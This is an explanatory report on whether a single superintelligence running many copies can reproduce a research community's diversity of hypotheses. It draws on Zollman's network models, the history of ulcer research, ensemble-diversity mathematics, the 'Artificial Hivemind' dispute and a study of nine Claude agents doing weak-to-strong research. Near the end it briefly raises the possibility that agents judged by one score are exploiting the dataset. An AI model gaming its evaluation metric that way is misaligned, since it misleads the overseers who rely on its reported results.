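# Can one superintelligence generate genuine internal diversity of hypotheses?

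## What a research community supplies, and what it would mean for one system to replace it

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that outperforms the best human experts at nearly every kind of intellectual work, including scientific research. If one such system did most of the world's research, it would take over work now done by many people in separate universities, laboratories and companies. Those people disagree about which theories deserve effort, so when a mistake convinces most of a field, someone often remains unconvinced and keeps collecting evidence against it. A single system might reason better than any of them and still lack this safeguard, if every part of it accepted the same mistake.

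Such a system might try to restore the safeguard internally by running many copies of itself, training variants that differ, giving its parts different starting assumptions, or setting some of them to attack the conclusions of others. But parts with a common origin may share errors that no amount of internal argument exposes. Whether the system can find the truth this way is a separate question from who should control a superintelligence, and whether any one company or state should. Someone could find the concentration of power intolerable and still expect the system's science to be excellent.

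Philosophers of science have studied the human side of the problem with mathematical models. Kevin Zollman's 2010 model is the most relevant here.

### How a community can learn the wrong thing

Zollman wanted to know whether scientists always do better by telling each other more. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes and retests his model. In it, a group of scientists has two methods for the same problem, such as two drugs for one disease, and each method has a fixed success rate that nobody knows. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine. A gambler can learn how well a machine pays only by playing it, and any coin spent on one machine can't be used to test the other.

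Every scientist starts with a prior, the probabilities she gives to hypotheses before seeing the evidence. In each round she picks the method she expects to work better and applies it 1,000 times. She then revises her expectations using her own success count and those of the colleagues she is in contact with, following Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. She never tries a method she thinks is worse just to learn about it. Zollman ran the process for 10,000 rounds and checked whether everyone had settled on the better method.

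The model represents a scientist's opinion of a method with two numbers, α and β, which work like counts of successes and failures from before the model starts. Her expected success rate is α/(α + β). After s successes in n trials, the numbers become α + s and β + n − s, so her new expectation is (α + s)/(α + β + n). In the basic version, α and β start between 0 and 4, so one round of 1,000 trials far outweighs them.

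Suppose a lone scientist has tallied 1 success and 3 failures for method A, and 3 successes and 1 failure for method B. She expects a success rate of 0.25 from A and 0.75 from B, so she uses B. If the true rates are 0.8 for A and 0.75 for B, her results with B will confirm her estimate, and she will never discover that A is better because she never tries it.

A group can escape this trap if somebody in it happens to favour A and reports good results. But early bad luck can put the whole group back in it. In Zollman's simulations the two success rates differ by only 0.001, so the better method often has a poor round. When everybody sees every result, a poor run by the people testing the better method reaches the whole group at once. Everyone switches, and nobody then produces the data that would reveal the error. In a ring, where each scientist hears only from two neighbours, a poor run leads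 the neighbours to switch, but scientists on the far side keep using the better method, which leaves time for their results to persuade the others to switch back. Zollman found that rings settled on the better method more often than fully connected groups did, but took longer.

Stubbornness can also keep scientists from dropping the better method after an unlucky result. Suppose a scientist expects a success rate of 0.52 from the better method and 0.50 from its rival, and then sees the better method succeed in 480 of 1,000 trials, a shortfall that chance alone would produce in roughly one round in ten. If her starting tallies of successes and failures were 2.08 and 1.92, her expectation falls to 0.48 and she switches to the rival. If they were 2,080 and 1,920, she held the same initial expectation much more firmly, and it falls only to 0.512. She therefore keeps using the method, and the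 group keeps getting data about it.

Limited communication and firm initial opinions each work alone, but the combination fails. Zollman raised the ceiling on the starting tallies into the thousands in groups of seven. Fully connected groups improved, but rings got worse because each scientist received too little evidence to overturn such firm opinions. More of the rings ended their 10,000 rounds without agreement. On this account, a community needs transient diversity, meaning disagreement about which approach to pursue that lasts long enough for people to test the alternatives and then gives way to agreement.

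### How far the result reaches

Rosenstock and colleagues reran Zollman's simulations over a much wider range of settings, with at least 10,000 runs for each, and found that restricting communication helps only when the methods are nearly equal, the group is small and the data are thin. With ten scientists and 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage shrank to under two percentage points when the gap between the methods grew from 0.001 to 0.01, and disappeared at 0.025. With 100 scientists and the original gap, rings found the better method 100% of the time and fully connected groups 99.12%, but the rings took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected groups. Even where restricting communication helps, it is an odd remedy, because it withholds evidence from people who have too little. Rosenstock and colleagues would prefer scientists who are stubborn or who explore,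 or stricter standards for how much data settles a question.

They do not extend this doubt to transient diversity, which they count among the few results that hold in all the models they discuss. Smaldino, Pérez Velilla and Werling (2024), in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, go further and argue that any mechanism that prolongs the diversity of solutions in a group will improve the solution the group finally agrees on, though the group will take longer to reach it.

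The evidence comes from several families of models. In one of these, the NK landscape, a solution is a string of N yes-or-no choices, and K sets how much the value of each choice depends on the others. When K is low, a searcher can improve one choice at a time and reach the best solution alone. When K is high, such a searcher gets stuck on a solution that no single change improves, even though much better ones exist. Densely connected groups do best when K is low, and sparsely connected groups do best when it is high. Errors in copying a colleague's solution, reluctance to adopt one that is only slightly better, and mild distrust between two camps also help by delaying agreement. But too much distrust can leave the camps permanently divided or lead them to agree on a poor answer.

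Experiments with people give more mixed support. In one game, players combined ingredients into potions, and good potions could become ingredients for later ones. More than half of the partially connected groups escaped the limits set by their early choices, but none of the fully connected groups did. However, a large study by Mason and Watts found that fully connected groups did best even on complex tasks. Smaldino and colleagues point out that the participants in that study kept trying different strategies even though they could see what everyone else was doing. A later experiment on a similar task may explain why, since people in it noticed what their neighbours were exploring and avoided duplicating it. So diversity does not have to come from ignorance or obstinacy. Reasoners who know what the others are doing can sometimes choose to try something different, which is encouraging for a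 single system that knows what all its parts are doing.

All these models also assume, generously, that everyone agrees on how good a given solution is and wants the group to succeed. The parts of one AI system may share a goal more readily than rival professors do. But at the frontier of any science, it is harder to assume that the quality of a solution is easy to judge.

### The bacterial theory of ulcers

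Zollman's historical example was peptic ulcer disease, in which sores form in the lining of the stomach or duodenum. Physicians had long considered two explanations, excess acid and bacteria. In 1954 Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, reported finding no bacteria in the stomach linings of 1,180 people. His staining technique was unsuited to detecting the spiral bacteria that live there. In the usual telling, researchers read Palmer's report, dropped the bacterial theory and spent the next three decades studying acid.

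The theory that bacteria cause ulcers was right. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in 1982. It causes more than 90% of duodenal ulcers and up to 80% of gastric ulcers, according to the Nobel Assembly's *Press release* (2005) announcing their prize. Drugs that reduced acid healed ulcers, but the ulcers often came back, and patients were cured only when treatment eradicated the bacteria.

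However, the story is a seriously flawed illustration of Zollman's mechanism, because researchers had almost abandoned the bacterial theory before Palmer published his study. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) searched a medical database for English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953, the years before Palmer's study. Of the 162 papers they analysed, 145 contained the string "acid". Four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed the idea in any detail.

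Radomski and colleagues offer several reasons for the bacterial theory's decline. Early claims to have found the responsible microbe had failed to replicate. Surgeons had learned to treat ulcers successfully by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion. During the Second World War ulcers became common among soldiers, and doctors turned their attention to stress. By then many researchers thought that ulcers arose from several causes acting together, and no longer saw two competing theories. Because the search covered only English-language papers in one database, more research on bacteria could have continued elsewhere. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that one misleading paper changed the field's direction.

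The case is therefore poor evidence that scientists can share too much. Radomski and colleagues doubt that history offers a better example, because a wrongly rejected theory usually keeps some defenders and the field stays divided. But the case is good evidence of what a field loses when almost nobody pursues an unpopular idea. In 1940, Freedberg and Barron reported spiral bacteria in ulcer patients and warned about the unsuitable stain. Their study was small and inconclusive, which was a reason to do a larger one, but hardly anyone did.

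### Three things a community supplies

In the ulcer case, the bacterial hypothesis itself survived. Researchers had seen bacteria in stomach ulcers under the microscope as early as 1875, and a reader in the 1940s could still find the idea in the literature. A stock of different hypotheses is one thing that a research community supplies. Zollman's model assumes this stock already exists, since its scientists know from the start what the two methods are, whereas real researchers have to think of the options first.

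The field lacked people who would keep working on the bacterial hypothesis while it looked unpromising. The ring networks and stubborn priors in Zollman's models protect this kind of persistence. Having the idea is not enough, because even a well-known hypothesis can't correct the field's errors if nobody tests it.

A community also has no single decision-maker who can end a line of work. The model assumes this, though it is easy to overlook, by letting each scientist choose her own method. In the ulcer case, Palmer could persuade other gastroenterologists, but he had no authority to stop Warren, a pathologist in Perth. Warren noticed small curved bacteria in about half of the patients whose biopsies he examined, always close to inflamed tissue. With Marshall, then a young clinical fellow, he went on to study biopsies from 100 patients, using techniques that the Nobel Assembly noted were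 generally available. They could start without the field's agreement, though they eventually needed their colleagues to believe them. Real communities only approximate this freedom, since a few large funders can withhold money from a line of research that no one has the authority to ban.

A group can have any of these without the others. A company's scientists may hold a dozen hypotheses while the company funds only one. Two camps may defend their theories for decades when the correct theory is one that neither has considered. A director can close a project that its staff wanted to continue. An AI system could therefore reproduce a research community's visible disagreement without reproducing the rest, and even the disagreement takes some care to measure.

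### What counts as one superintelligence

An AI model is a program that turns inputs, such as a question, into outputs, such as an answer. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which the *Glossary* of the NTIA, a US government agency, defines as numerical parameters that help determine the output. During training, software sets the weights by running the model on large amounts of data and adjusting the numbers little by little so that the outputs improve. After training, the developer can load the same weights onto many machines and run them side by side. Each running process is an instance, or copy. Instances of the same model share all their weights and differ only in the material and instructions they receive and in any randomness in how their outputs are generated.

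The number of instances could be very large. *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, describes "powerful AI" as a model that might itself involve several interacting models. Amodei predicts that by about 2027 computing clusters will be able to run millions of instances, each at superhuman speed. He compares such a system to a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners (reported in Fortune, 2026). The comparison conveys the amount of labour well, but the instances may not have a country's variety of opinion, since they could all be running on the same weights.

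In this report, "one superintelligence" means a system with one developer, one family of weights and one ultimate decision procedure, however many instances it runs. A family of weights may include variants, such as versions the developer has trained further for particular jobs. The ultimate decision procedure determines which hypotheses get resources and which the system accepts. It might be a single instance, a vote or a fixed rule. Two developers whose systems exchange every result would still have two superintelligences, because neither developer could shut down the other's research.

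Zollman's model suggests one way such a system could go wrong. Large groups do well in the model partly because each scientist draws her own prior, so at least one usually starts out favouring the better method. A million instances with one shared prior would all choose the same method in the first round. If it was the worse one and performed about as well as they expected, they would never switch. They would collect far more data than one scientist could, but only about the worse method.

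But a single system could probably fix this problem easily. Zollman's scientists get stuck because each of them cares only about the current round. A system with a single decision procedure could instead assign a twentieth of its instances to the method it thinks worse, or give them a prior that favours that method, then pool all the results and reduce the share as evidence accumulates. Kummerfeld and Zollman studied a related model in which each scientist tries the apparently inferior option with some small probability. According to Rosenstock and colleagues, fully connected groups did better than rings once the scientists explored enough on their own. Such exploration is hard to arrange in human communities, because a researcher who gives ten years to an unpopular theory bears most of the loss if it fails, while everyone gains if it succeeds, and no central body can simply assign the work.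 A system could assign it to instances that shared its goals, since they would have no careers to protect.

Of the three things a research community supplies, persistence looks the easiest for one system to provide, as long as its decision procedure keeps allocating effort to unpopular hypotheses. That condition matters because the same procedure rates those hypotheses as unlikely. Supplying hypotheses is a different problem. Reserving a twentieth of the effort for unlikely options helps only if the right option is on the list, and even ulcer researchers who suspected bacteria did not always consider the right one. Edward Rosenow, whose work on the bacterial theory was influential early in the twentieth century, blamed streptococci and thought the infection started in places such as the teeth and tonsils.

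## What counts as genuine diversity, and how to measure it

A language model asked the same open question a thousand times will give a thousand somewhat different answers. Whether that counts as diversity depends on what the word means, and researchers use it for at least four things.

The easiest to observe is varied outputs, where reasoners give different answers to the same question.

Independent errors are harder to observe. Two reasoners make independent errors if learning that one got a question wrong doesn't make it more likely that the other did too. People who build ensembles, sets of models whose outputs they combine, usually mean this by "diversity". *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) quotes a standard definition that two models are diverse if they "make different errors on new data points".

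Reasoners can also differ in their hypothesis spaces, the sets of hypotheses they can represent and would ever propose. Astronomers who built every planetary orbit out of circles shared one hypothesis space, so they could argue for centuries about how many circles to use without any of them suggesting an ellipse.

Reasoners have independent pursuit if each can keep working on a hypothesis that the others consider a waste of time, as Warren did in Perth. This depends on what they work on, so even two laboratories with identical opinions might have it if they divide up the hypotheses between them.

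### Where the four meanings come apart

Suppose two instances of one model study ulcers. One reads Palmer's negative report, and the other examines Warren's biopsies. They will give different answers, and each can pursue its own until someone pools the evidence, like scientists on opposite sides of Zollman's ring. Some of their errors are also independent, because an unlucky sample given to one instance doesn't affect the other. But they have the same hypothesis space and would misread the same evidence in the same way. If the model doesn't know that Palmer's stain was unsuitable, his report would mislead whichever instance read it. Once both instances have all the evidence, they will agree, whether or not they are right.

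Two reasoners with quite different training may both conclude that bacteria cause ulcers. Their outputs don't vary, but their agreement is still good evidence that they are right. If each is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time. So when they agree, they are right in 64 cases out of 68, or about 94%. Two instances that always give the same answer are right only 80% of the time. Telling these two kinds of pair apart takes many questions with known answers, including some that the reasoners get wrong.

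The remaining case is one mind that adds random noise to its answers, which is roughly how language models work. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software draws one at random using those probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature makes unlikely pieces come up more often. The outputs then vary more and occasionally include a hypothesis to which the model gives a low probability, which can be useful. But raising the temperature does little to bring out hypotheses to which the model gives almost no probability.

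Noise can also make a reasoner's errors independent of everyone else's without making its answers useful, as when it answers by tossing a coin. Independent errors are valuable only in reasoners that do better than chance, and most valuable in good ones.

Varied outputs are therefore the weakest of the four as a sign of a healthy community, since a noisy mind produces plenty of them and two well-informed, independent reasoners who agree produce none. They are also by far the easiest to measure, because you can measure them without knowing the right answers.

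### What a correlated group is worth

Statisticians can convert correlated errors into a number of reasoners. Write r for the error correlation, which is 0 when two reasoners' errors are unrelated and 1 when their errors always coincide. Suppose n equally accurate reasoners each estimate the same quantity, every pair of them has error correlation r, and v is the variance of one reasoner's error, a measure of how widely it scatters. The variance of the group's average is then

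v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n, which equals rv + (1 − r)v/n.

The second part, (1 − r)v/n, shrinks as the group grows, because private mistakes cancel out. The first part, rv, stays the same however large the group is. Since m fully independent reasoners would have a variance of v/m, the group is worth as much as m of them when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

This m is the effective number. *Hidden Clones* (2026) applies it to families of related AI models and credits the formula to a 1965 work by Kish. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived limits for sources with correlated errors and found that the limits "tend to be remarkably low".

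| Error correlation r | 10 reasoners | 1,000 reasoners | 1,000,000 reasoners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

A group's effective number cannot exceed 1/r, however large the group is. At a correlation of r = 0.5, two copies are equivalent to 1.33 independent reasoners, ten to 1.82, and a million to 1.999998. Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to detect in most experiments, makes a million copies equivalent to only about a hundred independent reasoners. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows that the same arithmetic holds for the share of correct votes in a group, so adding voters with correlated errors eventually stops making the result more reliable.

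In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) applied the formula to language models acting as judges. They made ten judges by instructing each of five models in two different ways, then had every judge choose the better of two answers in 1,133 cases where the right choice was known. The average error correlation was 0.21, so the ten judges carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. (Three leading models from different companies were more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56.) Ignoring the correlation can change a conclusion. In one set of comparisons between good and bad answers, the difference was statistically significant in 79% of samples when all ten votes were treated as independent, but in only 52% when the test allowed for shared errors.

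Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be, because the pattern of shared errors matters as well as the average. The correlation rises if most judges fail on the same cases, but if a small group of judges shares a weakness, the measured correlation can fall even while the majority's decisions get worse.

The correlation r has two other limitations. Part of any measured correlation comes from the questions, since even experts who have never met or read the same books will tend to get a very hard question wrong. The r between instances of one model therefore means little without a comparison to the r between separately built systems, or between people. Correlation also leaves out any bias that is the same on every question. If every reasoner overestimates every answer by 3, plus some independent noise, r is zero but the group's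 average is still about 3 too high.

### When disagreement improves an average

A different formula includes that constant bias. Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10 and two reasoners guess 8 and 14. Their average is 11, so the group's squared error is 1. The reasoners' own squared errors are 4 and 16, which average 10. Each guess lies 3 away from the group's average, so their disagreement, measured as the average squared distance from that average, is 9. The three numbers fit together exactly:

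group error = average error − average disagreement, or 1 = 10 − 9.

Krogh and Vedelsby proved in 1994 that this always holds, a result called the ambiguity decomposition. If the guesses had been 12 and 14, the individual squared errors would still have been 4 and 16. But the average guess would be 13, the disagreement would be only 1, and the group's squared error would be 9. The first pair does better because its members err in opposite directions. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) uses the formula to explain why averaging several AI models' forecasts beats the typical forecast in the group.

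Disagreement helps only if the reasoners don't become correspondingly worse to produce it. Stretching the guesses from 8 and 14 to 2 and 20 raises the disagreement from 9 to 81, but it also raises the average error from 10 to 82, so the group's error is still 1. Adding noise doesn't help either. Suppose a mind believes the answer is 13, but adds 3 to one guess and subtracts 3 from another, giving 16 and 10. The disagreement is 9, the same as for 8 and 14, but the average error is 18 and the group's error is 9, the same as if the mind had guessed 13 once. Wood and colleagues conclude that designers should manage a trade-off between diversity and individual accuracy, and that the many attempts to maximise diversity are mistaken.

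They also point out that people often cite the decomposition to explain why all ensembles work, although in this form it holds only for squared errors and simple averages. They derive similar formulas for some other ways of scoring and combining answers, but a majority vote on right-or-wrong questions has no such guarantee. Suppose three reasoners answer three yes-or-no questions. If each is wrong on a different question, every vote splits two to one and the majority is right all three times. If each is right on only one question, again a different one, every vote still splits two to one, so the amount of disagreement is the same, but the majority is wrong all three times.

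### Discovery needs only one good proposal

Averaging a group's opinions works well when the group as a whole is close to the truth, but a new theory needs only one person to think of it, provided that others can later recognise its merit. In 1980, no weighting of ulcer specialists' views about acid and stress would have produced the hypothesis that a bacterium causes ulcers.

For discovery, the useful quantity is coverage, the chance that at least one member of a group proposes the right hypothesis. Suppose each of 1,000 instances independently has a 1% chance of proposing it. The chance that all of them miss is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.00004, so coverage is 99.996%. With 100 instances it would be only 63%. The best case for a large population of copies is that numbers alone can raise a low individual success rate to near certainty for the group.

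The calculation assumes that the 1% applies to every problem. Suppose instead that 30% of problems have answers outside the model family's hypothesis space, so no instance would ever propose them. Coverage then cannot exceed 70%. A thousand instances almost reach that ceiling, and a million more add almost nothing. A second family of models that could reach a third of the missing answers would raise the ceiling to 80%, even if it were worse at everything else.

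A model's average success rate doesn't show whether more attempts would help. A model that proposes the right answer 1% of the time might have a 1% chance on each problem, so a thousand attempts at a problem would nearly always produce the right answer at least once. Or it might always solve one problem in a hundred and never solve the rest, so a thousand attempts would be no better than one.

In practice, a hypothesis space has no sharp boundary. A language model that samples its words at random could in principle produce any text, including the correct theory of anything. But if the chance of producing a particular theory is one in a trillion per attempt, a million instances that each try once have a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. For any realistic amount of computing, that theory is outside the space. The developer can move the boundary by changing the model's instructions or giving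 it new evidence, since either may raise a negligible probability enough to make finding the theory practical.

Coverage, the share of questions that at least one model answers correctly, can be much higher than the accuracy of a majority vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that fifteen AI models had 98.4% coverage, but that a majority vote was right on only 84.3% of the questions, worse than the best single model's 90.5%. When models failed, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The questions were multiple-choice, which makes high coverage easy to reach. If each had four options, fifteen people guessing at random would include the right answer 98.7% of the time. In research, nobody lists the hypotheses in advance, and a group that includes the right one still has to pick it out.

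### Counting ideas

Since nobody can check answers to an unsolved problem, researchers often fall back on measuring how varied a set of outputs is. The most direct way is to sort the outputs into categories by idea and ask how evenly they are spread. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of each idea, their entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Raising the number e to the power H turns this into an effective number of ideas. Four equally common ideas give exactly 4. If 90 out of 100 answers express one idea and 10 express another, the result is 1.38, because the set is not much more varied than one in which all the answers are the same. Ecologists use the same calculation to express the diversity of species in a habitat. It counts ideas and not reasoners, so it measures something quite different from the effective number of independent reasoners above.

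Sorting requires someone to decide which answers express the same idea. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) proposes a measure that needs only a similarity score for each pair of outputs, from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical. To calculate it for n outputs, one puts the similarity scores in an n-by-n table, divides every entry by n, and finds the table's eigenvalues, which are n numbers that show how much of the variation lies in each independent direction. The eigenvalues add up to 1, so they can replace the shares in the entropy formula. The score runs from 1, when all the outputs are identical, to n, when they have nothing in common. For two outputs with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. At a similarity of 0.8 these are 0.9 and 0.1, so the pair scores 1.38, the same as the 90-to-10 split.

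The similarity scores usually come from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get lists pointing in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two texts is 1 when their lists point the same way and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. The Vendi score's accuracy depends on how well the similarity measure captures meaning. If an embedding reflects style, two statements of the same idea will look different when one is formal and the other casual.

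Friedman and Dieng advise using their score together with a measure of quality, because nonsense scores as very diverse. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, ran into this problem when some of the smallest models in their study seemed unusually original in Japanese and Basque because they were producing incoherent strings of characters.

Many studies use the average similarity or distance over all pairs of items, which is simpler than the Vendi score. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 measures on datasets they built to differ in the number of topics, how evenly items were spread among the topics, and how far apart the topics were. The average over pairs did worse than several alternatives, and they advise against using it. Graph entropy was the best single measure overall, followed by the Vendi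 score, but no measure worked perfectly, and the results changed with the embedding model.

### The "Artificial Hivemind" dispute

The best-known evidence that AI models lack variety relies on average similarity. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 language models to each of 100 open-ended requests from real conversations, such as writing a motto or a metaphor. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to one request was above 0.8. Different models' responses were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same company produced an identical nine-word motto for a self-help page, and models from two different companies used several of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case.

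Jiang and colleagues called the phenomenon an Artificial Hivemind and warned that combining several models may not produce real diversity if their training overlaps. In one example, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. The 1,250 responses fell mainly into two groups on a two-dimensional plot, a larger one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the metaphor experiment with 15 newer models, collecting 750 responses, and had a language model label what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses. Sculptors, pickpockets and weavers each appeared in 14% to 18%, and there were many rarer comparisons, including glaciers, candles and calligraphers. (The shares add up to more than 100% because some responses offered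 several metaphors.) When they labelled 2,150 responses that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them, a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. Both sets of responses therefore had one main idea and many rarer alternatives, rather than two main ideas.

The models still look unoriginal after this correction. Among the 617 responses that settled on a single metaphor, the effective number of metaphors was 1.86, less than two equally common ones would give. Schaeffer and colleagues say they don't dispute this concentration. They also tested eleven other topics and found that time was among the least varied of the twelve, so it was a favourable example for the original claim.

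Schaeffer and colleagues' more general criticism is that Jiang and colleagues compared their similarity scores with those of responses to unrelated requests, which are typically around 0.1. Any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic, a language and a rough length, so Schaeffer and colleagues measured pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them passed the 0.8 threshold, depending on how the ideas were sorted. A score above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two responses express the same idea. An average of 0.8 is just as ambiguous, because it can come from mild rewordings of one idea or from one dominant idea mixed with a few odd ones.

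Some of the effect remains. The original same-request responses passed the threshold two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs, and responses from the same newer model were also highly similar, averaging 0.805. Jiang and colleagues are fairly cautious in the current version of their paper. They describe the two groups of metaphors as "visually prominent regions" of the plot, call the unrelated pairs a reference for the scale and not a matched baseline, and leave the causes of the similarity open.

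The two groups also disagree about remedies. Jiang and colleagues tried a word-sampling method that other researchers had designed to increase variety, found that most responses stayed similar, and argued that developers should address the problem in training as well. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that there was never good evidence that this method increases variety, and they changed the prompt instead. Telling the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery raised one measure of the spread of each model's responses by 66%. Among responses that could be sorted by idea, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. However, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance, and about twice as many responses could not be sorted. Prompting clearly makes the text more varied, but whether it produces more ideas is unresolved.

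Neither group compared the models with people, and without that comparison it is hard to call the models' output narrow. People have likened time to a river since antiquity, and a thousand people might do it as often as a thousand instances of a model. Davey and colleagues partly address this by giving 23 open-weight models 390 requests in 13 languages. About three human volunteers had already answered each request. The average similarity was 0.857 between responses from the same model, 0.750 between different models and 0.657 between different people. The gap between people and a single model also appeared when they measured similarity by shared four-character strings instead of embeddings.

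The study had only three human answers per request and left out the leading commercial models. But its result agrees with an earlier paper, *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025), which found that different models' responses to standard creativity tests resembled each other much more than people's did. The similarity doesn't seem to be fading as models improve. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 and found that responses from different companies' models had become more similar, though it had only one response from each model to each request.

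So current models probably do give less varied answers than people do, though the original study exaggerated how clearly its scores showed this. The finding has limited relevance to a system that does research, because it concerns only the variety of outputs. Comparing time to a river isn't an error, so these experiments cannot show whether the models make the same mistakes. They also reveal little about hypothesis spaces, since a model may be able to produce many metaphors that it rarely offers first. In the responses that Schaeffer and colleagues collected, 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only where a model had listed several metaphors. A thousand instances that each give only their top answer may therefore cover less of a model's hypothesis space than a few instances that each write a long list.

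## Parallel copies of one model

The metaphor experiments collected short answers, each written in seconds. A superintelligence doing research would run its instances for days or weeks, and in that time instances that began with the same weights and instructions can diverge widely.

Random sampling matters more over a long task than in a single answer, because each piece of text that a model generates becomes part of the input for the next. If one instance plans to start by cleaning the data and another plans to start with a new training method, each builds on its own plan, and within a day they may be running unrelated experiments. They will also have seen different evidence, because each instance sees only the results of its own searches and experiments. A developer can make the instances diverge further by giving them different instructions.

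Notes make these differences last. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so instances on long tasks keep notes and work from them when the earlier text no longer fits. If an instance has recorded an approach as a dead end, it probably won't try that approach again. After a week, two instances with separate notes resemble two people with the same education who have since worked in different laboratories.

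Parallel copies of a model have the same weights, so they will tend to choose the same next step whenever their notes agree. Suppose a model would start a research problem with one approach 70% of the time, a second 20% of the time and a third 10% of the time. Out of nine copies, about six would start with the first approach, and there is a 39% chance that none would start with the third. Copies that compare several options before choosing would probably cluster even more, because they would all compare them in the same way.

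### Nine copies of Claude

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had given an open research problem to nine instances of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each instance worked as an agent, running in a loop where it could write code, run experiments, read the results and decide what to do next.

The problem was how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. It stands in for a problem that people may face later, when they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

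PGR = (student's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy after training on correct answers − weak teacher's accuracy).

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a task of predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, and their best PGR was 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 within five days, over a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000. If the weak teacher were right 60% of the time, and the strong model would reach 80% after training on correct answers, a student with a PGR of 0.23 would be right 64.6% of the time and one with a PGR of 0.97 would be right 79.4% of the time.

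This is weak evidence about diversity, because the two people were tuning known methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. A comparison between two teams of nine agents is more useful. The researchers gave each agent in one team a different and deliberately vague direction, and gave the other team no directions. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, the researchers suggested that one agent use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, and that another consider reweighting the training data.

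To track how widely each team was searching, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as data filtering, ensembles and self-training (in which a model learns from its own predictions). They then calculated the entropy, in bits, of the families that the agents were working on at each moment. For nine agents, the entropy ranges from zero when all of them work on the same family to 3.17 bits when each works on a different one.

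The team without directions soon concentrated on a few families, including self-training, and its entropy fell sharply. The team with directions stayed spread out, improved faster and finished with a higher score. Anthropic reports that the team without directions still scored almost triple the human baseline, which would be a little under 0.69, so assigning directions added roughly 0.3 of the gap.

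A team's result was the score of its best method, so it benefited from having some agents try unlikely approaches. One successful method selected training examples by how well the weak teacher's labels fitted the strong model's internal representation of the text (PGR 0.75). Another trained first on the examples the weak teacher was most confident about (0.68). Many of the approaches that worked were ones Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. If they had assigned agents only to approaches they found promising, they would have missed some of these methods, much as ulcer researchers missed the bacteria.

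Wen and colleagues gave the nine agents their research directions, but don't say whether a person or a model drafted the list. In preliminary tests, Claude instead wrote a large pool of specific research ideas in advance. Self-training and a few other directions dominated the pool, and agents that worked from it made much less progress. Further rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced the skew but didn't remove it.

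That is discouraging for a system that has to produce its own diversity, but the test changed both who supplied the ideas and how specific they were. Claude's pool consisted of specific ideas, many of which sounded principled but didn't work, while the researchers' directions were vague enough for an agent to adapt as it learned. A system might also do better by simply assigning each agent one of the eleven families that Claude used for sorting. The families would be adequate as directions, and assigning them requires no originality.

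The high score should also be treated with some caution. The best method transferred well to mathematics (0.94) but less well to code (0.47), and the second-best worsened results on code. The researchers tried one of the leading methods on a full-size Claude model and found no improvement beyond noise. A team that searches widely but judges every idea by one score may partly be finding different ways to exploit the same dataset.

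### Were the agents alike, or copying each other?

All nine agents posted their findings to a shared forum that they could all read, so the undirected team was like the fully connected groups in Zollman's model, where one run of early results reaches everybody at once. A good early score for self-training might have drawn in even nine quite different researchers. Or the nine instances may have favoured self-training from the start because they shared a set of weights. No team in the April comparison worked without the forum, so the comparison can't separate these explanations.

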